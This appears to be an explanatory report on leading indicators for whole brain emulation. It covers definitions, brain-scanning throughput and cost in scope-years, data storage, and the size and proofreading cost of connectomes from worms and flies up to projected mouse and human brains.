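# Leading indicators for whole brain emulation, compared with those for AI built from scratch

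## What is whole brain emulation, and what counts as a leading indicator of it?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a whole brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. To make one, researchers would image a brain finely enough to see single neurons and the synapses (junctions) between them, then write software in which every neuron has a counterpart. In science fiction, the human version is called "uploading". Nobody is close to making one. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, still called the existing models of worm and fly brains "basic", though a worm has only about 300 neurons.

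Most of the field's vocabulary comes from two surveys. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), reviews what neuroscientists have achieved since. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI for forecasting because its goal was well defined, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". Forecasters of emulation can count many things, such as neurons recorded, synapses mapped and cells simulated, but it is hard to know which of these counts matter and how high they have to go.

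### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and how its processor changes them, so old programs run as they used to, but it leaves out the voltages inside the chips. A simulation matches a system's outputs but doesn't necessarily reproduce the inner processes that cause them.

Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Suppose a system has a state x(t), which changes by a rule f under inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

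x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F = f also holds under a one-to-one mapping between their states. Outputs alone are not enough to tell a simulation from an emulation, because many different choices of F and G give the same O over any tested period.

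Taken strictly, this definition would rule out emulating brains, because even three neurons can form a chaotic circuit, in which tiny errors in the starting state grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already in the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the author's style and opinions and can write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The model fails here because the diary contains far less information than one would need to determine the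 state of the author's brain.

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) uses "de novo" for the route to human-level AI in which people design and train AI from scratch, without copying a brain. Language models belong to this route. The paper distinguishes it from whole brain emulation and from "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows loosely from the brain's principles.

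### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues name three capabilities that an emulation needs. Researchers must record the activity of neurons in a living animal, usually with electrodes or a microscope that films fluorescent indicators inside the cells. They must also map the brain's wiring and build a model that uses both kinds of data.

Mapping a brain destroys it, because after the animal dies, technicians chemically fix the tissue, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. It shows which cells connect, but much of how they behave, including how readily each one fires, can't be determined from the map alone. Recordings of neural activity supply some of the missing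 information, since modellers can adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity resembles the animal's. They can also hold back some recordings to test the finished model. Ideally, both kinds of data come from the same animal, whose brain activity must be recorded before the brain is sliced.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 list required the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan and simulate the result, but it did not separately require recording the brain while it was alive. They considered it an open question how much of a neuron's function could be deduced from its image, and one of their milestones was demonstrating that this kind of deduction works.

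Which indicators matter for a human emulation still depends on whether function can be inferred from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that physical limits will keep recording every neuron of a mammalian brain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then infer function from structure in large ones. Whole-brain recording would then be needed only in fish, flies and worms. But even a perfect human connectome would not be enough to emulate a human brain if the plan fails.

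### What would count as an emulation

In practice modellers need a line between emulation and simulation that they can check. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "minimal brain emulation", and the report's later website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives the criteria most compactly. The model must

- cover approximately all the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
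- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which have no internal spatial structure and simply sum their inputs and fire at a set level;
- run at the timescale on which neurons spike.

A model that passes is only a candidate, and how closely it matches the animal is measured separately. The list also leaves out plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that learning depends on, so a minimal brain emulation could be unable to learn anything.

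The meaning of "approximately all" has also changed. The preprint version counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A 2024 fruit fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues has just over 127,000 neurons, according to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. That is about 91% of a fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, which meets the preprint's threshold but not the website's.

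Schons prefers a stricter standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires neurons with several internal compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals that modulate whole circuits, and a virtual body. Forecasters who give a date for "brain emulation" may mean either standard, and the two could be met many years apart.

### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels of detail from workshop participant John Fiala. Level 1 consists of abstract modules like those of classic AI, and level 2 consists of brain regions and the connections among them. Level 3 models the average activity of populations of neurons. Level 4, the spiking neural network, models the firing of individual neurons. Level 5, electrophysiology, adds the ion channels, currents and voltages in the separate compartments of each cell. Level 6 adds the concentrations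 of metabolites and neurotransmitters, level 7 adds proteins and gene expression, and levels 8 and 9 add the states and positions of protein complexes. Level 10 models single molecules, and level 11 models their quantum interactions. On this scale, the minimal brain emulation is at level 4, and Schons's faithful one is at roughly level 5.

Participants in an informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, though two were more hopeful about coarser models and two thought the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. A poll of invited experts is weak evidence, and Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail as unresolved in 2025.

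Whole brain emulation depends on whether the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that its larger-scale behavior can be predicted without modeling the finer details. A computer has it, because one can predict the result of a calculation from the logic operations alone, ignoring the electric currents that carry them out. A turbulent fluid lacks it, because small eddies keep altering large ones, so a model that omits the small eddies goes wrong. If events inside a synapse affect the rest of the brain only through the strength of the signal it passes on, a model can replace the synapse's chemistry with a few numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such separation exists at any practical scale.

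### Five animals

Researchers hope to settle such questions on small brains before attempting large ones. Zanichelli and colleagues follow five organisms. The last column of the table below gives the number of doublings needed to get from the neuron count in the previous row to the one in the current row.

| Organism | Neurons (approximate) | Doublings from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | – |
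| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 8.4 |
| Fruit fly (adult) | 140,000 | 0.5 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 9.0 |
| Human | 86 billion | 10.3 |

The worm is the obvious place to start, since biologists published its connectome in 1986 and its wiring varies little between individuals. But only a few of its neurons seem to fire spikes, so lessons from it may not carry over to animals whose neurons mostly do. The zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can use a microscope to image activity across most of its brain. The fly's brain is about half the size of the larva's but has somewhat more neurons, and the fly has a much richer set of behaviours, including courtship songs and fighting.

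The later steps are larger than neuron counts suggest, because a microscope has to image the brain's whole volume. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary sheet from the same project, says a human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's. The largest jump in the table is from mouse to human. Sandberg and Bostrom put a large mammal between the two, partly to test how well memory and individuality survive emulation.

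### What makes an indicator useful

A leading indicator is something we can measure now that tends to change before the event we want to forecast. The term is most familiar from economics. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) lists six criteria that the National Bureau of Economic Research used to grade such series: how important the variable is and how well economists understand its role; how well the series measures it; how consistently the series has turned before the economy did; how regularly it has tracked past booms and recessions; how soon economists can tell a real turn from noise; and how promptly the figures come out.

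Economists can answer the questions about timing and regularity because recessions recur. Human brain emulation has never happened, so no one can check how far ahead of it any indicator moved. A forecaster has to rely more on reasons to expect that an indicator will move first, and four requirements seem to cover most of these reasons.

A leading indicator must change before human whole brain emulation is achieved. A working mouse emulation would probably come before then, but revenue from renting out emulated workers would come only afterward.

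People must be able to measure a leading indicator repeatedly on one scale. The number of neurons recorded is not enough on its own, because recording a million cells slowly and recording a few hundred every millisecond are different achievements. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons by the sampling rate, with the rate capped at 200 measurements a second.

A leading indicator needs a known threshold, the value it must reach before whole brain emulation becomes possible. The threshold for neurons mapped is about 86 billion for a human brain, but no one knows how many molecular details a model must include per synapse.

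Finally, a leading indicator needs a stronger link to the outcome than correlation. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggest looking for such links in AI by asking experts for the milestones on the way to an event, diagramming which depend on which, and watching the ones that many others depend on. A connectome is a good indicator by this standard because an emulation requires one. The size of the largest brain simulation is a poor indicator, since anyone with a big enough computer can run 86 billion randomly wired model neurons and learn next to nothing about how close an emulation is.

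Zarnowitz advised economists to combine several indicators into an index, since any single one may mislead. Watching several indicators is sensible for emulation too, but averaging them is risky because abundant computing power does not make up for a missing connectome. The date of emulation depends on whichever necessary capability arrives last.

### From an indicator to a date

Suppose an indicator has the value C today and doubles every d years. After t years it will have reached C × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the basic extrapolation:

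years remaining = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current value)

The logarithm is just the number of doublings still to go. (For a cost, which has to fall, one uses the halving time and turns the fraction upside down.)

Suppose a laboratory images 10 cubic millimetres of brain tissue a year and doubles its output every two and a half years. If the emulation it wants to build requires 640 cubic millimetres a year, the laboratory needs a 64-fold increase, or six doublings, which would take 15 years.

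If the threshold is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date it is reached shifts by about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), or 25 years in this example. If the laboratory needs 640,000 cubic millimetres a year, the wait is 40 years. If it needs only 0.64, it passed the threshold about ten years ago, and something other than imaging must be delaying the emulation.

Errors of this size are quite possible. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed for a human emulation rise ten-million-fold, or about 23 doublings, between levels 4 and 6, the range their workshop favoured.

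How many years an error shifts a forecast depends on how fast the indicator grows. Sandberg and Bostrom were relaxed about their estimates because, on the computing trends they used, a tenfold increase in complexity added only about five years. A thousandfold error would then shift the forecast by about 15 years. Experimental data have grown more slowly, roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 summary sheet. At that rate, a doubling every 4.3 years, the same error would shift the forecast by about 43 years.

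The formula also assumes that the doubling time is constant. An error in the doubling time changes the forecast proportionally. In the invented case, a doubling time of five years would turn 15 years into 30. A mass market has helped keep the pace steady for computers, but brain imaging and recording depend on research money and small groups. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. One large funder could therefore change the pace of progress.

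## How finely and how fast can brain tissue be scanned?

Scanning speeds are hard to compare because laboratories quote them at different resolutions, and some of the best-known figures are projections for scans that nobody has done. Even so, scanning may be the easiest part of emulation to track, since a brain has a known volume and a microscope's speed is easy to measure.

### From a brain to a stack of images

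Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that stabilise its structure, then remove it. For electron microscopy, they also soak it in osmium or another heavy metal to make the cell membranes stand out. Large brains have to go through this process in slabs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that slabs about a millimetre thick have worked reliably, but cutting them smoothly gets harder as brains get bigger.

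The next step is to slice the tissue finely. In one approach, a diamond knife cuts sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, a tape collects them, and the microscope images them one by one. In another, the microscope images the face of the block, a knife or an ion beam removes a thin layer, and the microscope images the fresh surface. Either way, a lost section interrupts every neuron that crosses it, and an axon (a neuron's output fibre) one millimetre long runs through 50,000 sections of 20 nanometres.

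One automated tape machine would need 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain, cutting 4,000 sections a day of about a square millimetre each, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024). Two hundred machines with wider blades could slice a mouse brain in under two days and a human brain in about 11 years, but imaging would still take longer.

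Expansion microscopy avoids most of the fine slicing. Researchers embed a thicker slice, typically 50 to 70 micrometres, in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies. They treat the proteins so that the tissue can stretch, then add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue's molecules apart, ideally by the same factor in every direction. A second swelling gel can enlarge the sample again. Researchers also stain the tissue with fluorescent dyes, and an ordinary light microscope can then photograph details that were too small for it before expansion. One protocol takes four or five days and enlarges tissue about 24-fold in each direction.

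### Why resolution has stopped being informative

A scan divides tissue into voxels, the three-dimensional version of pixels. The voxels must be small enough for software to trace the thinnest axons, which are only about 50 nanometres across and run pressed against their neighbours. With 50-nanometre voxels, such an axon is one voxel wide, and software can't tell where it ends and the next one begins. It is about three voxels wide at 15 nanometres and five at 10. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, but the cleft between their two sides is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide, so it also needs voxels of about 10 to 15 nanometres.

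Zanichelli and colleagues give 10 to 20 nanometres as the usual required resolution. Collins and colleagues consider a method good enough for tracing if its voxels are smaller than 18 nanometres on every side, or smaller than 13 by 13 by 46 nanometres. Researchers avoid going much finer because halving the side of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight. Even going from 15 to 10 nanometres produces 3.4 times as many voxels.

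Imaging has been sharp enough for emulation since 1944, when electron microscopes got below 2 nanometres. Further gains in resolution would therefore be of almost no help in forecasting when an emulation will arrive. A more useful indicator is the volume of tissue that a laboratory can image per day at a resolution fine enough for tracing neurons.

### Electrons, visible light and X-rays

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all existing connectomes. The fastest machines split one electron beam into 61 or 91, each scanning its own small patch. A 91-beam microscope can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put its average at 100 to 200 million after allowing for downtime and sample changes. *ZoomSEM* (Shou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also gives an effective rate of about 200 million pixels a second, because the machine keeps stopping to move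 the sample and refocus. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up. The grey images show the shapes of cells in great detail but little about which receptors or ion channels a synapse has. A modeller may need that information to work out how strongly the synapse acts.

Expansion microscopy preserves much more of it. Tavakoli and colleagues introduced LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025). They expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold, stained its proteins densely, and imaged it with a standard light microscope at an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. This was enough to trace axons and dendritic spines (the small bumps on which many synapses sit), with an accuracy Zanichelli and colleagues consider comparable to the best electron microscopy.

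Fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins in the same LICONN volume. Tavakoli's group used them to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and to locate gap junctions, direct electrical connections between cells that are only about 2 nanometres wide and usually hard to find with electron microscopy. Each extra round of labelling means imaging the tissue again, but the group also trained a neural network to predict where some proteins are from the structural image alone. If that works across the whole brain, it could save many rounds. LICONN's weakness is its speed, about 17 million voxels a second, although the group used an inexpensive standard microscope that had not been optimised for throughput.

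X-rays can pass through much thicker samples, so the tissue needs less slicing, and it can usually be imaged by another method afterwards. But researchers generally need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and the queue to use one is long. High doses also damage the sample. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific collaboration of roughly ten synchrotron facilities, has reached a cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, scanning a human brain would take a little over two years. However, SYNAPSE is aiming for a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to map cells and long-range fibres but far too coarse for synapses. One 300-nanometre voxel covers as much tissue as 27,000 voxels of 10 nanometres.

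Other groups have resolved single synapses with X-rays under specialised laboratory conditions, but Zanichelli and colleagues judge the technique too slow to scan whole brains. Collins and colleagues still recommend exploring X-rays before anyone invests heavily in scanning a human brain by other means.

### Scope-years

These speeds can be compared in scope-years, each equal to one microscope running continuously for a year. Zanichelli and colleagues assume a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres and voxels 10 nanometres on a side. Each cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels, so the brain contains 5 × 10^17. At 200 million voxels a second, one microscope would take 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, to scan the brain, and twenty would take about four years.

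*Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a similar estimate of twenty microscopes running for about five years, or 100 scope-years, from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research charity. Both figures are projections, and nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

A human brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, is 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain, so scanning it would take between 190,000 and 240,000 microscope-years. To finish in ten years, a project would need at least 19,000 microscopes. At $4 million each, roughly the price of a 61-beam model, the microscopes alone would cost at least $76 billion.

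Even this estimate is optimistic, because it uses the top of the range for average speed. At 100 million voxels a second, the lower human figure doubles to 380,000 scope-years. Actual scans have been slower still. A 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that pace, a mouse brain would take 438 years and a human brain about a million. Part of the difference comes from that scan's finer voxels, which had about half the volume of a 10-nanometre cube. The rest comes from the microscope's lower speed, which averaged about 67 million voxels a second over the whole period.

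LICONN imaged 0.00095 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a microscope running continuously would cover 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a mouse brain would take about 390 scope-years and a human brain about 940,000. This is slightly faster than the 61-beam electron microscope. The electron microscope records voxels about four times as quickly, but LICONN's voxels are nearly five times as large and still small enough for tracing. The comparison overstates LICONN's advantage, because a 6.5-hour run includes few of the interruptions that slow down a scan lasting most of a year.

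Faster optics could help a great deal, but expanding the tissue gives the microscope much more volume to scan. Expanding it 24-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 13,824. Collins and colleagues estimated how fast scanning would be with existing light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, and different amounts of expansion. Two designs that need 24-fold expansion would be only about twice as fast as LICONN. A third has sharper optics and might need only 4.5-fold expansion, which multiplies the volume by 91. It images the top layer of the gel, dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light, and moves on to the next. In theory, it would scan a human brain in about 11,000 microscope-years, so 1,100 microscopes could finish in ten years, with equipment costing around $340 million.

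| Method | Basis of the estimate | Price per microscope | Scope-years, mouse | Scope-years, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated transmission electron microscope (2020) | Scan of 1 mm³ | $250,000 | 1,500 | 3.6 million |
| 61-beam electron microscope | Scan of about 1 mm³ | $4 million | 438 | 1.05 million |
| Beam-deflection electron microscope (2024) | Projection | $500,000 | 140 | 333,000 |
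| 91-beam electron microscope, 10 nm voxels | Projection | Several million dollars | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN on a standard microscope | 6.5-hour scan | Not given | 390 | 940,000 |
| Faster of the two light-sheet designs, 24-fold expansion | Untested combination | $104,000 | 155 | 373,000 |
| Light sheet with dissolving gel, 4.5-fold expansion | Untested combination | $300,000 | 4.7 | 11,000 |

The last row is the most doubtful. In the actual experiment behind it, Wang and colleagues expanded a mouse olfactory bulb only twofold. They could reconstruct axons, but the resolution was too low for some dendrites (a neuron's input branches) and synapses. There is also no established way to slice large expanded tissue without damaging it, and a human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long. The gel can distort over long distances or tear when handled.

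ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope from the Allen Institute, can image 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day. At that rate, imaging a human brain expanded 24-fold would take only about 900 scope-years. But the value of that speed is limited by the resolution, because each voxel would cover 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres of the original tissue and the thinnest axons would be barely one voxel wide.

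The electron-microscope rows give only a rough idea of how quickly throughput is rising, because they provide just two data points and one is a projection. Both transmission systems in the table are modified versions of the same second-hand microscope. The newer one steers its beam across nine image tiles before it has to move the sample. Its builders estimated that four of them, running 65% of the time, could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. That would be about seven times the 2020 rate per microscope, or a doubling roughly every 17 months. The table's figure of 140 scope-years seems to assume no downtime, and would be about 200 if the microscopes ran 65% of the time.

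### How much data a scan produces

Zanichelli and colleagues have published two sets of storage estimates, which differ by a factor of two. The preprint gives about 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes) for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (10^21 bytes each) for a human one. The website version gives about 0.5 exabytes and 1 to 1.4 zettabytes. Both have the same number of voxels, but the preprint uses two bytes per voxel, while the website's figures are consistent with one byte, which is enough for 256 shades of grey.

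Voxel size has a larger effect on storage. Collins and colleagues use 18-nanometre voxels at one byte each and estimate only 86 petabytes (0.086 exabytes) for a mouse brain and 206 exabytes for a human brain. At the 2023 hard disk price of about $11 per terabyte, storing the mouse scan would cost a little under $1 million and the human scan about $2.3 billion. Storing a human scan with 10-nanometre voxels at one byte each would cost about $13 billion.

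However, storage probably won't delay a human emulation. A neural-network compression method has shrunk electron microscope images by up to 128-fold with little harm to later tracing, which would cut the $13 billion storage cost to about $100 million. Moving the data also looks manageable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a human brain in a year at two bytes per voxel would generate about 600 terabits a second, or about 5 after compression. Google has demonstrated 13,000 terabits a second inside a data centre. Labelling 30 different molecules would multiply the flow by 30, but the compressed data would still fit within that capacity.

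### The largest scans so far, and attempts to speed them up

Researchers have imaged whole brains at synaptic resolution only in small animals such as worms, flies and larval zebrafish, whose brains are all smaller than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. The largest densely reconstructed samples from mammals are about one cubic millimetre each, one from the visual cortex of a mouse and one from the temporal cortex of a person who had epilepsy surgery. The human sample produced 1.4 petabytes of data and makes up less than a millionth of a human brain.

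Current projects aim to scan 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. According to Schons, a US National Institutes of Health programme launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. Starting from one cubic millimetre, the scanned volume would have to double about nine times to cover a mouse brain and about twenty times to cover a human one.

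Some of those doublings might come from software. Shou and colleagues scanned the same pieces of mouse cortex at 4, 16, 32 and 64 nanometres per pixel and trained a neural network, ZoomSEM, to reconstruct the sharp image from a blurred one. A microscope can then scan coarsely, and the network fills in the detail. Scanning at 64 nanometres instead of 4 records 256 times fewer pixels, but the measured speedup was 29-fold, because moving the sample and processing the data take time at any resolution. Scanning at 16 nanometres gave a 10-fold speedup.

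These gains are relative to a 4-nanometre scan, which is finer than tracing strictly needs. Compared with a 10-nanometre scan, 16-nanometre pixels reduce the pixel count only about 2.6-fold, and the number of sections to cut stays the same. Accuracy is a bigger worry. At 16 nanometres the network placed even synaptic vesicles (tiny packets of neurotransmitter) correctly, but at 64 it made small errors inside cells. Shou and colleagues compared automatic segmentations of the restored and original images to test whether software could still find cell outlines, but this did not measure how many connections in a finished connectome would be wrong. A network that fills in typical-looking tissue could be fine for studying cell types and still lose the particular connections that distinguish one brain from another.

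Other 2026 funding is going towards wider access. In the autumn the US National Science Foundation announced a five-year, $19 million project to build a National Connectomics and Ultrastructure Volume Observatory, led by the neuroscientist Davi Bock at the University of Vermont. Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images used to make the first wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole brain. According to UC San Diego, a partner in the project, about $15.7 million will pay for equipment and staff in Vermont and $3.3 million for shared imaging and computing in San Diego. Four pilot projects, including one on connections in the mouse hippocampus, will test the observatory on different organisms and sample sizes.

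The observatory could give many more laboratories experience with high-throughput microscopy, but it probably won't scan a record volume of tissue. The entire Vermont share would buy about four 61-beam microscopes, compared with the twenty in the mouse projections. Bock wants to run many smaller, comparative projects for researchers who don't have such microscopes, rather than map another "Mount Everest" connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

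## How large a wiring diagram can be reconstructed, and at what cost?

To turn a scan into a wiring diagram, software must trace the neurons and people must correct its mistakes. In mammals, these corrections are expected to cost far more than the imaging, so forecasters should give more weight to the hours of human work per neuron than to the size of the largest scan.

### Segmentation and proofreading

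Software first aligns neighbouring sections. If two images are slightly out of line, a thin axon can seem to continue into the cell next to it, and such misalignments are a leading cause of later errors. The software then segments the stack, assigning each voxel to a cell. One widely used program, Google's flood-filling network, starts at a single voxel and works outwards, classifying which surrounding voxels belong to the same object. Other programs search for synapses.

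Segmentation makes two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so the synapses on a stray piece are missing from the wiring diagram. A merge error joins pieces of different neurons, which adds connections that don't exist. Even a good segmentation contains many errors because axons are long. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* (2025) reports an average of 108 micrometres of axon between errors in a sample of mouse hippocampus, or about nine errors per millimetre.

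Proofreaders scroll through the images, joining what the software wrongly split and separating what it wrongly merged. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. The mouse figure is for a hard case. Zanichelli and colleagues give 40 hours for the local branches of a single axon from a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex. They estimate this costs about $400 if the proofreaders earn $10 an hour, though a laboratory buying the service might pay $500 to $1,000. Truckenbrodt, a scientist at the research nonprofit E11 Bio, gives similar figures of 30 hours and £1,000.

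### The largest connectomes

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, of a worm, in 1986. They traced its roughly 300 neurons by hand, combining images from several animals. The work took over ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Nobody finished a much larger connectome until 2020, when Google and its collaborators released a human-checked map of half a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections.

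The wiring diagram of a complete female fly brain followed in 2024. FlyWire, the consortium that mapped the brain, counts 139,255 proofread neurons and over 50 million synapses. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that the proofreading took 33 person-years, shared among volunteers from the public and 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories.

The current record is a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image its 0.082 cubic millimetres (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025; final version in *Cell*, September 2026). Proofreading its 166,691 neurons took an estimated 44 person-years, or about 32 minutes per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. The female brain took about 28 minutes per neuron, so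 both are consistent with Schons's figure for flies.

The map of the male fly includes nearly all the fly's neurons but lacks many of their connections. Software detected 312 million connections in the scan, but only 40.1% of them, or about 125 million, join two proofread neurons. The proofread neurons account for 94% of the sending sides of synapses but just 42% of the receiving sides, so most of the missing connections must end on fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. About 18% of the software's detections were false, and it missed about 19% of the real connections. Berg and colleagues consider their map at least as complete as earlier ones by the usual measures. A minimal brain emulation needs an accurate connectome, but it isn't clear what percentage of connections would be enough.

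The cubic-millimetre samples of mouse and human cortex are about twelve times larger than the male fly's nervous system, but people have checked very little of them. The MICrONS consortium imaged the mouse sample continuously for six months, according to its paper *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the axons of about 1,700 of the sample's estimated 120,000 neurons.

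| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Connections | Neurons proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | about 300 | – | All, traced by hand |
| Half a female fly brain | 2020 | 25,000 | 21 million | Nearly all |
| Female fly brain | 2024 | 139,255 | Over 50 million | Nearly all |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | 125 million | Nearly all |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million, mostly unchecked | about 1,700 |
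| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | about 16,000 | – | 104 |

The largest reconstructed wiring diagram grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to 166,691 in 2026. That is nine doublings, or one every 4.4 years, and at that pace a mouse connectome is about 38 years away. Starting from the half fly brain of 2020 instead gives a doubling every 2.2 years and a mouse connectome in about 19 years. I put little weight on either estimate, because a single project can change the count so much. For example, ten cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, at the density of the MICrONS sample, would contain about 1.2 million neurons, seven times the current record.

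### Zebrafish and mouse projects

The first whole vertebrate connectome will probably be a larval zebrafish's. Several groups have imaged a larva at synaptic resolution, and a team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has scanned the brain of a fish whose neural activity it had already recorded. Getting both the recording and the scan from one fish took hundreds of attempts. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading was the most laborious part. Schons expected the full connectome in 2026. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) still described the fully proofread map as upcoming, though Google had released a preliminary version.

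Most of the work on mice is part of BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. It has $150 million for 11 projects over five years. The most prominent is a $33 million effort led by Harvard to reconstruct and proofread 10 cubic millimetres of hippocampus, which should produce about 25 petabytes of data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in NIH priorities seem to have affected its funding in early 2025, although the technical work appears to be continuing without NIH support.

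A second BRAIN CONNECTS team, at the Allen Institute, plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of a loop that links the cortex with deeper regions. The team received about $6.1 million in its first year. In the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today*, a MICrONS researcher says the NIH wants these projects to demonstrate feasibility before anyone tries to map the entire mouse brain. Outside the United States, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 grant to a group in Cambridge that hopes to map the brains of small vertebrates first and then the mouse brain.

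### What a mouse connectome would cost

Wellcome's 2023 report gives the most detailed estimate for a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million and human proofreading $7 to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts this estimate and adds about $800 million for alignment and segmentation. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total. That fits the top of Wellcome's range for proofreading costs, but at the bottom of the range the share would be about 86%.

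The labour behind these billions is uncertain. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* gives about 100,000 person-years, which is under three hours per neuron, far below the 40 hours for a pyramidal cell. Some of the gap is reasonable, because about 52 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny. But if each of the other 18 million took 40 hours, they alone would need 360,000 person-years.

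Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse in about five years for $100 million, mainly because of three developments.

PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025, generates many possible ways to assemble neuron fragments. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons scores how closely each result resembles a real neuron in its branching, curvature and proportions, and the system rejects the implausible ones. Schons puts its throughput at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, about 80 times the earlier rate. At that speed, proofreading a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years.

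Google's researchers seem to assume a similar total. They later built MoGen, a program that generates synthetic neurons, and used its output as extra training data. This removed 4.4% of the remaining errors, which Google Research equates to saving 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. At that rate, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years. This probably doesn't independently confirm the earlier total, since both numbers may come from the same measurement, but it suggests that Schons's hours are hours of human work.

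However, the 80-fold improvement assumes a slower starting rate than Wellcome's estimate does. Dividing PATHFINDER's 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour by the published gain of 84 gives a starting rate of 800, at which a mouse brain would take about 310,000 person-years. Wellcome's estimate is 100,000, and against that PATHFINDER reduces the work only about 27-fold. Its developers also measured the gain on high-quality images from one kind of electron microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues want to see it repeated on other datasets.

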